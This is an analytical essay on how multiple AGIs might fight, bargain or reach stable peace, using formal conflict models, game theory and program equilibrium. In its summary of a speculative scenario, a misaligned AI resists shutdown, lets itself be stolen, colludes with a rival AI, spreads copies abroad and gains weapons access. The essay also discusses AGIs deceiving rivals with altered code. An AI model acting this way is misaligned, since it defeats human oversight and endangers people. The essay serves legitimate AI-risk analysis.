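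A rival can also benefit by staying out of a fight. Suppose A leads B by 10 days and C by 15, an attack takes 25 days, a defence takes 20, and A can attack only one rival at a time. A can destroy B on day 25, before B's defence is ready on day 30. But A's own defence then won't be ready until day 45, and C can destroy A on day 40. If A attacks C first, B can destroy A on day 35. A leader that foresees this may defend itself instead, so a third AGI can protect the second. This protection doesn't require an agreement, but it disappears if A can attack both at once.

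*If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, an online essay, is much more pessimistic about large numbers of AIs. It argues that the spread of AGIs that obey their human owners would create a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the others, although all would do better if none did. An owner could order an AGI to hide, improve itself and attack first. If each AGI had an independent 2 per cent chance of receiving such an order in a given year, the chance that at least one would receive it that year would be 6 per cent with three AGIs and 64 per cent with fifty.

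The essay's pessimism depends on a hidden AGI eventually finding an attack that works. In the LAD model, a completed defence stops every later attack, so most such attacks would come too late. If defences become obsolete, though, each new AGI adds another possible attacker for as long as it exists. The essay suggests that people might survive with a handful of AGIs, perhaps if a loose coalition of them used surveillance to stop others from appearing. Such a coalition would resemble a single leader to everyone it excluded.

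### Counting copies

The model also treats each AGI as one agent, although an AGI could run as thousands of copies. If the copies share the same goals, counting them as rivals would make the world look more multipolar than it is, because they would not prevent one set of goals from dominating. They may also share the same flaws, so one method of attack could work against all of them. But an attacker would still have to find and disable every copy, which could be hard if they run in different countries.

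### A scenario with a one-month lead

AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) imagines a race with both coalitions and copies. The American company OpenBrain leads two domestic rivals, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs, by one month and the Chinese company DeepCent by more than six months. The scenario changes two main assumptions of the group's earlier *AI 2027* by giving the leader close competitors and having its AI resist being shut down.

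OpenBrain's Agent-4 is misaligned and far better at hacking than any human expert. Under the timing rule, it would beat both domestic rivals if an attack took less than a month. Instead of attacking them, it prepares for the possibility that people will shut it down. It lets Chinese hackers steal a copy of it because it hopes to find computing power and an ally.

DeepCent's AI, Deep-1, is also misaligned and secretly works with the stolen copy. With the copy's help, Deep-1 becomes nearly as capable as Agent-4 within weeks, and DeepCent renames it Deep-2. Meanwhile, NeuroMorph merges with Elaris and adopts Elaris's AI, Elara-3, so there is one fewer close competitor. Elara-3 is aligned and helps to expose Agent-4. The American government then orders OpenBrain to shut Agent-4 down and transfers most of the company's computing power to Elaris.

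Agent-4 has already sent copies of itself abroad, and now releases itself publicly. More than a dozen governments start using it, and it gains access to some of their weapons. Agent-4 and Deep-2 still estimate only a 10 per cent chance of taking over the world, and expect Elara-3 to overtake them, so they settle for dividing space among the three AIs.

The one-month lag affects this result less than people's behaviour does. The leading AI loses because its developers can still shut it down, and the narrow gap matters mainly because Elara-3 is ready to replace it. Theft removes most of DeepCent's six-month lag. The ending also requires Elara-3 to be aligned and the United States to have far more computing power than its opponents. The scenario's author is more optimistic about alignment than the rest of the team, and assumed a more competent American government than the one in *AI 2027*.

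According to AI Futures Project, having more companies increases both the chance that at least one builds an aligned AI and the chance that at least one builds a misaligned one. An aligned AI can gain human support and doesn't have to maintain a false story, while a misaligned AI can use harmful methods and act without permission. If Elara-3 had been misaligned too, people would have had no powerful AI on their side during the negotiations.

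The scenario is informed speculation, so it is not evidence about how likely such alliances are. Kokotajlo, who helped shape it, thought the events were a little too fast and too optimistic. He thought the United States might have kept racing and won, or a world war might have followed. The author thought the settlement could plausibly collapse, but explored the version in which it holds largely because that was easier to model.

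## If attacks can fail by chance or be repeated

In the LAD model, the lag, attack time and defence time fully determine whether an attack on a defending rival succeeds. But chance could also affect the outcome. A defence a day from completion might still hold, and a complete one might fail because of an unnoticed flaw. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein suggest replacing their yes-or-no rule with a contest success function, which gives the probability that an attack succeeds, but they only sketch how this might work.

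### From capability to a chance of winning

Economists apply these functions to many kinds of conflict. *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions* (Hirshleifer, 1989) lists military combat, election campaigns, lawsuits, industrial disputes and sibling rivalry. One side's success can depend on the ratio of the two sides' committed resources or on the difference between those amounts.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein give a formula for each possibility. C1 is the computing power the leader uses in the conflict and C2 is the computing power the laggard uses, but they can also stand for capability.

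Ratio form: leader's chance = C1^m ÷ (C1^m + C2^m)

Difference form: leader's chance = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−k × (C1 − C2)))

The numbers m and k determine how much an advantage matters. Bressler and colleagues' model of two hostile states uses a version of the ratio form, and Emery-Xu and colleagues' model of a technology race uses the difference form.

Suppose capability doubles every four months and the laggard is four months behind. The leader is then always twice as capable. In the ratio form, it wins with probability 2/3 if m is 1 and 8/9 if m is 3, because the formula then cubes the ratio. With a lag of seven weeks, about as long as the median AI model has recently led Epoch AI's index, the leader would be only 1.32 times as capable. Its chance of winning would be 0.57 if m is 1 and 0.70 if m is 3.

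In the difference form, the same four-month lag can give the leader very different chances of success. If k is 0.5, a leader with capability 2 has a 0.62 chance against a laggard with capability 1. Eight months later, their capabilities are 8 and 4, and the leader's chance is 0.88, although it is still twice as capable as the laggard.

The choice of form also affects the proposal to limit AGIs' resources. Suppose the limits halve both capabilities, from 8 and 4 to 4 and 2. The leader's chance falls from 0.88 to 0.73 in the difference form but stays at 2/3 in the ratio form. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think dropping their remaining assumptions is unlikely to change what their proposals achieve. But if the ratio form is right, limits that reduce both AGIs' capabilities by the same proportion help only by changing the durations.

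### Combining chance with timing

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein suggest connecting these formulas to the LAD model by letting capability or effort grow with the time since an AGI began takeoff, then applying the formula at the moment of the attack. A simple version counts the days each AGI has worked on its attack or defence since completing takeoff, and assumes the AGIs have equal computing power. The table uses the earlier example of a 40-day attack and a 20-day defence.

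| Lag | Leader's work by day 40 | Laggard's work by day 40 | Timing rule | Leader's chance, m = 1 | Leader's chance, m = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 40 days | 10 days | Leader wins | 0.80 | 0.98 |
| 15 days | 40 days | 25 days | Laggard survives | 0.62 | 0.80 |

Under the timing rule, the result flips when the lag reaches 20 days. Under the ratio form, the leader's chance of success rises gradually as the lag grows, so a difference of a few days matters much less. The ratio form also allows a half-finished defence to give the laggard some protection and a finished one to fail.

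The formula can't fully replace the attack time, because a sensible model would also need a minimum time for preparing an attack. With a lag of 30 days, the laggard has done no work before day 30, so the ratio form makes the leader certain to win after a single day of preparation.

A model in which attacks can fail would also have to specify what happens when the leader doesn't win. In the LAD model, both AGIs survive a failed attack, so a 2/3 chance of success means a 2/3 chance of a unipolar outcome. If the two instead fight until one destroys the other, a unipolar outcome is certain, and the only uncertainty is which AGI wins. Hirshleifer notes that such a probability can also represent each side's share of the prize. The leader would then get two thirds of the resources and the laggard one third, which is a multipolar outcome.

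These possibilities give the AGIs different incentives to attack. With the earlier payoffs (1 for victory, 0.6 for peace, 0.5 for a failed attack and 0 for destruction), an AGI that would survive a failed attack gains by attacking if its chance of success is above 0.2. A laggard half as capable as the leader has a 1/3 chance of success if m is 1, so it would attack a leader that held back. In a fight to the end, an AGI gains by attacking only if its chance of winning is above 0.6. The leader would still attack, since its chance is 2/3, but the laggard would not.

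### Why the shape of takeoff matters

In the simple model, it makes no difference whether AGIs improve steadily during takeoff or in a late burst. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein acknowledge that this no longer holds if the chance of victory depends on capability.

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* gives an example in which a project needs a year to get from human-level AI to strong superintelligence. It takes nine months to reach the crossover point, after which the AI's own work drives most of its improvement, and three more months to reach strong superintelligence. If one project starts six months before the next, it reaches strong superintelligence in month 12, while the second project reaches the crossover point only in month 15. Bostrom concludes that the first project would have a decisive strategic advantage.

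The simple model doesn't support that conclusion, because the shape of takeoff doesn't change the lag or the time needed to attack or defend. If takeoff lasts a year, the laggard is six months behind, and after takeoff an attack takes eight months and a defence takes one, then the leader can attack in month 20 but the laggard's defence is ready in month 19. The laggard survives however far ahead the leader was in month 12.

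The table shows what changes when capability matters, with capability set to 1 at the human level and 100 at strong superintelligence. In the first row, capability doubles over nine months and then grows fiftyfold in three. In the last row, the fiftyfold growth comes first. The chances are calculated using the ratio form with m = 1, assuming that the leader can attack as soon as it completes takeoff.

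| Growth during the 12-month takeoff | Leader in month 12 | Laggard in month 12 | Leader's chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow, then fast | 100 | 1.6 | 0.98 |
| Same percentage growth throughout | 100 | 10 | 0.91 |
| Fast, then slow | 100 | 63 | 0.61 |

The lag and takeoff time are the same in every row, so Bostrom is right that a late burst of progress can turn a modest lead in time into an enormous lead in capability.

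But that lead may not last. If progress stops at 100, the leader's chance in the first row is still 0.98 in month 15, but it falls to 0.79 in month 17 and to 0.5 in month 18, when the laggard catches up. An attack that takes eight months to prepare would come too late to benefit from the lead. Bostrom's conclusion therefore holds only if the leader attacks within a few months or keeps improving. A strong superintelligence might well be able to do both.

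### Whether the leader's chances can fall

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein claim that if capability grows at least linearly, the leader's chance of winning stays constant or rises over time. This is true in the difference form but not in the ratio form.

Suppose the leader began takeoff six months before its rival, and each AGI's capability equals the number of months since its own takeoff began. In the leader's month 12, their capabilities are 12 and 6, so the leader is twice as capable. In month 60, they are 60 and 54, so the leader is only 1.11 times as capable, though the difference is still 6. The table compares this linear growth with two kinds of faster growth.

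| Growth in capability | Ratio in month 12 | Ratio in month 60 | Leader's chance in the ratio form, m = 1 | Difference in capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 2.00 | 1.11 | Falls from 0.67 to 0.53 | Constant |
| With the square of time | 4.00 | 1.23 | Falls from 0.80 to 0.55 | Grows |
| Doubling every six months | 2.00 | 2.00 | Stays at 0.67 | Grows |

In the ratio form, the leader's chance falls even if growth follows the square of time. It avoids falling only if the percentage growth rate never declines. If progress eventually levels off, the laggard catches up and the leader's chance falls towards one half in both forms.

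A leader whose chances are falling has a reason to attack soon. If growth is linear, a leader that needs at least a 0.6 chance of winning a fight to the end has only until month 18 to attack. The next section discusses how such shifts also affect whether two AGIs can keep an agreement.

### Whether leads grow or shrink

People who study AI competition disagree about whether leads will grow. Kokotajlo argued in 2019 that a leader could gain a decisive strategic advantage even if AI progress was gradual, but later found he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. His *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* compares two projects to identical cars that speed up as they join a motorway. The distance between the cars grows, but the gap in seconds stays the same. That gap shrinks if a strong wind pushes both cars, as public research might push both projects.

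Suppose, for example, that a follower has 300 ideas and gains 10 a year, while the leader has 330, which puts it three years ahead. Progress then speeds up tenfold, so public research gives each project 100 new ideas a year, and the leader finds 11 more that it keeps secret. After a year, the leader has 441 ideas and the follower has 400. The lead has grown from 30 ideas to 41, but it has shrunk from three years to about five months because the follower now gains ideas faster. The leader still has about 10% more ideas than the follower.

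If ideas are the measure of capability, the leader's chance of winning therefore rises in the difference form and stays about the same in the ratio form. Under the timing rule, which counts only the lag in time, the leader is much worse off unless attack and defence times shrink too.

Suppose a takeover needs a lead of 300 ideas, which would take 30 years to develop at the old pace but only three at the new one. The leader in the example is 41 ideas ahead. His review therefore concludes that keeping a three-year lead through the acceleration would be almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a 30-year one in the twentieth century.

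One commenter asked whether the ability to take over should depend on the lead in ideas instead of the lead in time. Kokotajlo replied that it might, and admitted that his model was "a bit janky". He still thought a decisive advantage was possible, and that a single corporation would probably be able to gain one if it did 30 per cent of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years.

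Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage only if its military capability grew extremely fast or jumped suddenly. If the gains were gradual, other states could start their own projects and keep up. The leader would also have to overcome its rivals' nuclear deterrents. They don't predict gains that rapid, but argue that anyone who wants the United States to race for superintelligence has to assume them, even though the risk of losing control is theoretically highest when growth is very rapid.

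In the ratio form, the leader's chance of winning depends on how much capability grows during the lag. With a lag of four months and a doubling every month, the leader is 16 times as capable and wins with probability 0.94 if m is 1. If capability doubles only every two years, the leader is 1.12 times as capable and its chance is 0.53. A lag of eight years would still make it 16 times as capable, but Katzke and Futerman think it unlikely that a single state could develop superintelligence unimpeded.

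The argument is weaker if small advantages are decisive. For example, if m is 10, a leader 1.12 times as capable as its rival wins with probability 0.76.

### A model of economic leads

*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma 2026), a RAND report, models when an economic lead grows or fades. It tracks the gaps between a leading and a following bloc in how good their AI is, how widely they use it and how much hardware they have. Imitation and the spread of knowledge tend to close these gaps. But better AI encourages wider use, which provides experience that helps improve the AI.

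If hardware is plentiful and the gap in quality doesn't feed on itself, the leader pulls away when

effect of use on quality × effect of quality on use > catch-up rate in quality × catch-up rate in use

In one of Sytsma's examples, each gap would close at a rate of 0.2 a year on its own, but each effect has a strength of 0.9. The product of the effects is 0.81 and the product of the catch-up rates is 0.04, so the gaps grow. In another example, the catch-up rates are 0.25 and the effects are 0.05 and 0.1. The product of the effects is 0.005 and the product of the catch-up rates is about 0.06, so the gaps close.

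The leader also pulls away if better AI directly speeds up further improvement, as in an intelligence explosion. When hardware is scarce, the leader can still pull away by spending its higher income on more hardware.

Sytsma simulated thousands of 20-year races between blocs, with initial advantages lasting 3 to 24 months. The blocs returned towards parity in about 20 per cent of the runs. In 39 to 62 per cent, depending on the initial advantage and how quickly investment responded, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's. About 96 per cent of these runs included an intelligence explosion. In the other runs where the leader pulled away, its income averaged only 1.3 times the follower's after 20 years.

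These percentages depend heavily on the assumptions. Sytsma drew the yearly rate at which a quality gap grows or closes on its own from a range of −0.3 to 0.5. Every value above zero counts as an intelligence explosion, so this choice of range meant that about five eighths of the runs had one. Sytsma presents the results as patterns, not forecasts. He also notes that if catching up became easier as the gap widened, the lead could stop growing once it was very large.

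The simulations also suggest that a follower should act early. In Sytsma's test, the follower intervened once the leader's income was five times its own. Strong measures to slow the leader's research and limit its hardware prevented a hundredfold gap in 93 per cent of the extreme cases without an intelligence explosion, but only 12 per cent of those with one.

Sytsma doesn't claim that an economic advantage would let the leader coerce its rival. If income determined the outcome of a conflict in the ratio form with m equal to 1, the leader would have a 0.99 chance of victory with a hundredfold advantage, but only a 0.57 chance with a 1.3-fold advantage. Even with an intelligence explosion, the hundredfold gap took about ten years on average to develop. At that pace, the ratio grows by about 17 per cent every four months, which is slow compared with attacks that take days or weeks. Economic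 leads therefore matter most if both AGIs survive the first attack and remain rivals for years.

### More than one attack

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein assume a single round, which they think is reasonable if the first encounter between two AGIs is likely to settle the outcome. They consider repeated encounters an important topic for future work.

A leader that can keep attacking can be likely to succeed eventually, even if each attack has only a small chance. Ten independent attacks that each have a 0.1 chance of success will succeed at least once with probability 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 0.65. After 22 attacks, the probability is 0.90. If the leader keeps attacking and the chance per attack never falls, a multipolar outcome is temporary, because an attack will eventually succeed and produce a unipolar one.

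The chance of success would probably change from one attack to the next. A failed attack may reveal the leader's methods, allowing the laggard to repair the flaws the attack exploited. But the leader may also learn about the laggard's defences, or become more capable between attacks. Each case in the table starts with a 0.1 chance of success.

| Chance of success after each failure | At least one success in ten attacks | At least one success in unlimited attacks |
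|---|---|---|
| Rises by a tenth | 0.83 | 1 |
| Stays the same | 0.65 | 1 |
| Falls by a tenth | 0.49 | 0.64 |
| Halves | 0.19 | 0.19 |

If the laggard learns quickly enough, it can survive indefinitely with a good probability, even though no single defence is perfect.

The attacks may also all depend on the same unknown. Suppose there is a 0.1 chance that the laggard has a fatal flaw, and each of ten attacks will succeed if and only if the flaw exists. If the first attack fails, the other nine will too. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore 0.1, whereas it would be about 0.65 if the attacks were independent.

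Repetition can make an attack worthwhile even if a single attempt isn't. With the same payoffs, one attack with a 0.1 chance of success is worth 0.55 to the leader, less than the 0.6 it gets from peace. If it can try ten times and failures add no further losses, attacking is worth about 0.83.

Retaliation can reverse this. Suppose the laggard has a 0.1 chance of destroying the leader after each failed attack. Over ten attacks, the leader wins with probability 0.46, the laggard with probability 0.42, and both survive with probability 0.12. Attacking is now worth only 0.52 to the leader, so the leader prefers peace.

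But retaliation protects a multipolar world only as long as it deters the leader from attacking. If the leader attacks anyway, perhaps because it underestimates the laggard, retaliation raises the probability of a unipolar outcome from 0.65 to 0.88, because either AGI may destroy the other.

### Defences that stop working

The LAD model leaves no room for most of these repeated attacks, because it treats a completed defence as permanent.

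That would be true only if the defender's systems never changed and nobody invented a new kind of attack. But the model's AGIs improve themselves whenever they can. An AGI may introduce new flaws each time it rewrites its own software, and its improving rival may find attacks that the old defence was not designed to stop.

Suppose a defence takes 20 days to prepare and works for 15 days. Even if the laggard starts each new defence as soon as it completes the last one, it is unprotected for 5 days in every 20. A leader that has an attack ready and can see when the laggard is exposed will win. If the leader has to pick a day at random, each attempt has a 0.25 chance of success. If each defence lasts at least 20 days, the laggard is never exposed.

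The original lag doesn't appear in this calculation. Once the laggard has survived the first attack, its safety depends on whether it can renew its defences before they become obsolete. The leader must do the same, so a laggard that can update its defences quickly might eventually become the safer of the two.

A victory may not be permanent either, because human engineers might restore a destroyed AGI from a backup. The leader would then have to find every copy, or attack again each time someone restored one. If the AGI were restored with better defences, the first attack might only have made it harder to destroy.

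## If the AIs can bargain

The LAD model assumes that AGIs cannot avoid conflict by making a deal. This is a strong assumption, because a laggard that expects to lose could offer the leader most of what it wants in exchange for survival. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein expect such offers to fail because neither AGI could trust the other. Human states also struggle to trust each other, but AGIs might be able to make promises that states can't.

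### Why rational agents would fight

In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asked why rational leaders go to war. War destroys lives and resources, so both sides would be better off if they agreed on its outcome in advance and didn't fight. An explanation of war therefore has to show what stops the two sides from finding a deal they both prefer, not just that one side expects to gain from fighting.

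Suppose the stakes are worth 1 in total, the leader would win them all with probability 0.8, and fighting costs each side 0.05. War is then worth 0.8 − 0.05 = 0.75 to the leader and 0.2 − 0.05 = 0.15 to the laggard. Any deal that gives the leader between 0.75 and 0.85 and leaves the rest to the laggard is better for both. Fearon's general condition, where p is the leader's chance of winning, is

p − leader's cost < leader's share < p + laggard's cost

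The range is as wide as the two sides' combined losses from fighting. It exists even if the leader is sure to win, because taking everything but losing 0.05 in the fight would leave the leader with 0.95, less than a peaceful share of 0.96. Earlier sections fixed the value of peace to the leader at 0.6. If the AGIs can bargain, the laggard can raise that value until an attack is no longer worthwhile.

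The range may be very narrow if attacks cost each side little. If an attack through computer networks costs each side only 0.001 of the stakes, the range is 0.002 wide, and a laggard that is sure to lose can keep at most 0.001 of the stakes. Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni (2022), in *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, warn that a conflict that is costly for people might not be costly for AGIs. For example, a war that ruined cities might cost the AGIs very little if their computers survived.

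### Bluffing about strength

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein rely on two of Fearon's explanations for war. One is that each side has private information about its strength or willingness to fight, and reasons to lie about it.

Suppose the laggard makes one final offer without knowing how strong the leader is. The leader's chance of winning is either 0.6 or 0.9, with equal probability, and each side again loses 0.05 if they fight. A weak leader would accept a share of 0.55, but a strong one would insist on 0.85.

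| Laggard's offer to the leader | Weak leader | Strong leader | Laggard's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | Accepts | Accepts | 0.15 |
| 0.55 | Accepts | Fights | 0.25 |

The laggard makes the lower offer, although that offer leads to war half the time. It would make the higher offer only if it were more than 75 per cent sure that the leader was strong. A strong leader can't prevent this by announcing its strength, because a weak leader would also claim to be strong. Demonstrating an attack might be more convincing, but it could show the laggard which flaws to repair.

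Agreement is easier when war is more costly. Clifton (2020), in *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, describes Fey and Ramsay's result that a peaceful settlement exists only if war is costly enough. The settlement has to satisfy the strongest possible version of each side. In the example, a strong leader needs 0.9 minus its cost of fighting, and the laggard, which wins a quarter of the time on average, needs 0.25 minus its cost. These demands total at most 1 only if fighting costs each side at least 0.075.

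Honest disagreement about who would win can also prevent a deal. If the leader puts its chance of winning at 0.8, the laggard puts the leader's chance at 0.6, and each expects to lose 0.05 of the total stake by fighting, then the leader wants at least 0.75 and the laggard wants at least 0.35. That adds up to 1.1, which is more than there is to divide. No deal is possible if the leader's estimate exceeds the laggard's by more than the combined losses from fighting.

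Goldstein expects such disagreements to be common between AIs and people, partly because AI capabilities are hard to measure and no past war offers guidance. He also thinks AIs and people may analyse evidence differently. That last reason seems weaker for two AGIs with similar designs, but they would also have no past wars between AGIs to learn from.

If AGIs can make deals, the proposal to give them less information about their rivals looks much worse. In the final-offer example, a laggard that knew the leader's strength would always offer just enough to avoid war. Uncertainty alone raises the probability of war from zero to one half. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein defend the proposal on the grounds that their model excludes deals, but that defence no longer applies here.

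Better information doesn't always bring peace, though. In *War as a Commitment Problem*, Powell (2006) points out that Britain grew more certain about Hitler's aims before it went to war with Germany. It fought because it concluded that no concession it was willing to make would satisfy him. Some civil wars also continue for years after both sides have learned how strong the other is.

### When concessions make an attack more tempting

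The other explanation is that the two sides can't commit to a deal. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein argue that the laggard has no reason to concede anything, since the leader would still benefit from attacking afterwards. They add that the leader's chance of winning stays constant or grows over time, so any concession increases its incentive to attack later.

This argument ignores how a concession changes the value of peace. A leader that already has most of the stakes has less left to win. The table compares three concessions for a leader that starts with 0.6 of the stakes and would win a fight with probability 0.8. Fighting reduces its payoff by 0.05.

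| Laggard's concession | Leader's share in peace | Chance of winning | Value of attacking | Gain from attacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.15 |
| A fifth of the stakes, with no military use | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.75 | −0.05 |
| A fifth of the stakes, with some military use | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| A twentieth of the stakes, with great military use | 0.65 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.25 |

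A concession without military use removes the leader's reason to attack. One with some military use weakens that reason but doesn't remove it. Only the last concession increases the leader's incentive to attack, because it raises the leader's chance of winning by 0.15 while giving up 0.05 of the stakes. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's claim therefore holds for concessions that add more to the leader's chance of winning than to its share of the stakes.

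States have faced this problem when bargaining over strategic territory. Powell gives the examples of Czechoslovakia in 1938 and the Golan Heights in 1967. For AGIs, the equivalent might be advanced chips or access to a rival's code. Goldstein sees the same problem in bargains between AIs and people over whether an AI may improve itself or must accept an off-switch, because any compromise would change each side's power. To keep the peace, a laggard should offer something the leader values but can't easily use in an attack.

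Stakes that the AGIs can't divide create a related problem. If only one of them can control a particular system, they could let a simulated war decide who gets it. Clifton uses an example of this kind from Powell's paper. If both trust a simulator that gives the leader an 80 per cent chance of winning, drawing a random result from it is better for both than a real war. But if the laggard wins the draw, the leader would get nothing by surrendering and an expected payoff of 0.75 by fighting, so it would gain by breaking the agreement. Powell concludes that indivisible stakes are really a commitment problem.

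### When power shifts

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein worry that a leader whose chances improve will attack later, but Powell's account suggests that the more urgent danger may come from the AI that is behind.

Suppose the leader's chance of winning will soon rise from 0.8 to 0.95, and each side always loses 0.05 of the stakes still to be divided if they fight. The leader can expect 0.75 from fighting now or 0.90 from fighting later, so it prefers to wait. The laggard can expect 0.15 from fighting now. If it waits, it can expect nothing from fighting and the leader can offer it almost nothing, so the laggard has reason to strike early.

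The leader would like to prevent this by promising the laggard a good share of the future, but the laggard knows that the leader will want to renegotiate once it becomes stronger. The leader can make up for this lack of trust only by giving the laggard something of value before power shifts.

Whether the leader can give the laggard enough to prevent an attack depends on how much of the total value is available before the shift. If half is available, the leader can give the laggard 0.15 immediately and still end up with 0.85, which is better than war. If the laggard expects the worst possible terms after the shift, no deal is possible when less than 15 per cent is available beforehand. With only a tenth available, for example, the laggard would attack even if the leader offered all of it.

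A deal is much easier to reach when the shift in power is small. If the laggard's chance of winning fell by only one percentage point before the two could bargain again, just over 1 per cent of the total value would have to be available. This is why Powell finds that large, rapid shifts in power lead to war.

Such shifts might be more common between AGIs than between states. Monteiro and Debs (2018), in *An Economic Theory of War*, note that large and rapid economic shifts between states are very rare. Goldstein expects AI capabilities to grow with more data and computing power, sometimes in sudden jumps, and perhaps much faster once AIs improve themselves. If two AGIs care about resources that will last for centuries and their relative strength changes within weeks, almost all the value of those resources comes after the shift, so only a small part could be handed over in advance.

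The laggard will strike early only if it has some chance of success. If the leader would always strike first, as in the LAD model with equal attack times, the laggard gains nothing by trying. Even a real chance of success may not favour the laggard, because, as Goldstein notes, a rising power may expect a preventive attack and strike first itself.

### When the leader is about to lose its advantage

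Under the timing rule, power can instead shift from the leader to the laggard. Suppose an attack takes 40 days, a defence takes 20 and the lag is 30. The leader can attack successfully only between days 40 and 50 after its takeoff ends, because the laggard completes its defence on day 50. The leader is therefore the declining side, although it may still be the more capable AGI.

The laggard could promise to hand over most of its resources after day 50 if the leader holds back. But by then the laggard would have its defence and no reason to keep the promise. As Powell explains, an opponent whose power is temporary will use it to secure more while it can. So the leader attacks on day 40, even though both AGIs would have preferred a deal.

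Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) describe Powell's similar point about surprise attacks. If an actor could gain by striking first but doesn't, its opponent gets the advantage instead, which is equivalent to a large, rapid shift in power. Suppose whichever AGI strikes first wins with probability 0.8, and fighting reduces each side's payoff by 0.05. If each is equally likely to be first, war is worth 0.45 to each, less than the 0.5 each would get from an equal division. But each could get 0.75 by breaking the deal and striking first, and no division of the stakes can give both that much.

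The laggard could instead agree not to build a defence. If the leader can check this, it no longer has to attack before a defence is ready. It is sure to win a war but would lose the equivalent of 0.05 of the stakes in fighting it, so it has no reason to attack a laggard that leaves it at least 0.95. The laggard survives, but it has very little and remains vulnerable. If the leader later finds a way to attack and lose only 0.01, the laggard has to give up still more.

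Powell points out that having to keep devoting resources to defence, which earlier gave the leader a reason to attack, can also rule out a deal. Suppose two AGIs can keep a deal only if each permanently devotes 0.06 of the stakes to defence, while war would take 0.05 from each. Peace leaves them 0.88 to divide, but war is worth 0.90 to them in total, so no deal can satisfy both. They could avoid this if they found a way to trust each other that used fewer resources.

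### Whether AGIs could keep promises

States often break agreements because no authority above them can enforce the terms. A commenter on Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's draft suggested that AGIs might be able to make agreements they cannot break. If so, the laggard could promise to compensate the leader after acquiring a defence, the leader could promise not to attack, and each would believe the other.

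Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think AGIs will keep bargains only if their designers give them basic drives to be honest and cooperative, and that such AGIs would not be expected-utility maximisers. That seems too strict, because an AGI could maximise expected utility while placing a high value on keeping its word. Proving to a rival that it has this value is the harder problem.

One way might be to let the rival inspect its code. Clifton explains program equilibrium, an idea Moshe Tennenholtz introduced in 2004. Each player in a game chooses a program that can read the other's program before making a move. Tennenholtz applied this to the prisoner's dilemma. In Clifton's version, each player loses 1 if both cooperate and 2 if both defect. If only one defects, it loses nothing and the other loses 3.

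In the ordinary game, both players defect and each loses 2. Suppose instead that each player chooses a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise. The programs match, so both cooperate and each player loses only 1. A player that switches to a program that always defects makes the other program defect too, and loses 2. Neither player can gain by changing programs, so cooperation is stable.

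Two AGIs could use similar programs to keep a peace deal, which would let them rely on terms they could not otherwise trust. A weak laggard would still not get good terms, because a leader that is sure to win would demand at least 0.95 of the stakes.

A program equilibrium assumes that the programs control what the players do. Clifton gives the example of two robots that read each other's code and then each press a button. If neither can verify that the code controls the button, a robot might display a cooperative program and defect anyway. An AGI could also show its rival an altered copy of itself and keep the real one elsewhere. An AGI that can rewrite itself might make a sincere promise and later remove the code that would make it keep that promise.

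Inspection also carries a security risk, because the code that proves an AGI's peaceful intentions may reveal the flaws a rival needs for an attack. DiGiovanni and Clifton, in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, extend the idea of program equilibrium to agents that have private information and can disclose it conditionally. An AGI might, for example, reveal its strength only if its rival's program guarantees that the rival won't use the information to attack. But this again requires the AGI to verify which program its rival is running.

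The AGIs could avoid some of these problems by building a new AGI together. They might give it a mix of their goals, weighted 80 to 20, and then transfer their resources to it. Because both would help design the new AGI, neither would have to search the other's existing code for hidden motives.

The transfer would still be dangerous. If the laggard gave up its computers first, the leader could keep its own and take control of the successor. Handing over resources in many small steps would limit what either AI could gain by stopping early. Once the successor was stronger than both, it could enforce the rest of the agreement.

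The threat that people will shut down an attacker can deter an attack, and it could also enforce an agreement. Suppose a leader is sure to win a war but would lose the equivalent of 0.05 of the stakes in fighting it. The leader would keep an agreement that gives it 0.8 of the stakes if its chance of being shut down for attacking were above 0.15. Early AGIs might therefore be able to trust each other more than states can, but only while people can still control them.

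### When binding promises cause a war

Binding promises can also make conflict more likely, because an AGI can use them to make threats. In the first example, any share between 0.75 and 0.85 for the leader was better for both AGIs than war. Each AGI would want to be the first to commit to a demand near its preferred end of that range. Clifton calls this a commitment race and compares it to two drivers who head towards each other and throw out their steering wheels.

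Suppose the leader can either stay flexible or commit to fighting unless it gets 0.83. The laggard can stay flexible or commit to fighting unless it gets 0.23. If both are flexible, the leader gets 0.80 and the laggard gets 0.20. The table shows the leader's payoff first.

| | Laggard commits | Laggard stays flexible |
|---|---|---|
| Leader commits | War: 0.75, 0.15 | 0.83, 0.17 |
| Leader stays flexible | 0.77, 0.23 | 0.80, 0.20 |

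If one AGI knows that the other has committed, it does better to give way. But if they choose at the same time, the only equilibrium in which both are equally likely to commit has each committing 60 per cent of the time, so the probability of war is 0.36. This is true even though both AGIs are rational, know each other's strength and can make promises that they cannot break.

More destructive wars make such commitments less attractive. If fighting reduced each side's payoff by 0.20 instead of 0.05, each AGI would commit only 15 per cent of the time. The probability of war would fall to about 0.02, though any war would do more damage.

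Clifton suggests that AGIs could make more careful commitments. Each would commit to fighting only if its rival rejected a particular fair division, such as 0.80 for the leader. This works if both use the same method to decide what is fair. If one thinks shares should match each side's chance of winning and the other thinks they should be equal, each may be committed to rejecting the division the other considers fair.

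One of Clifton and colleagues' central claims, "Capabilities aren't Sufficient", is that capable AGIs might still fail to avoid a conflict that is costly by their own standards. The commitment race shows how this could happen. More intelligence may help two AGIs find fair divisions, but it doesn't determine which division both should accept.

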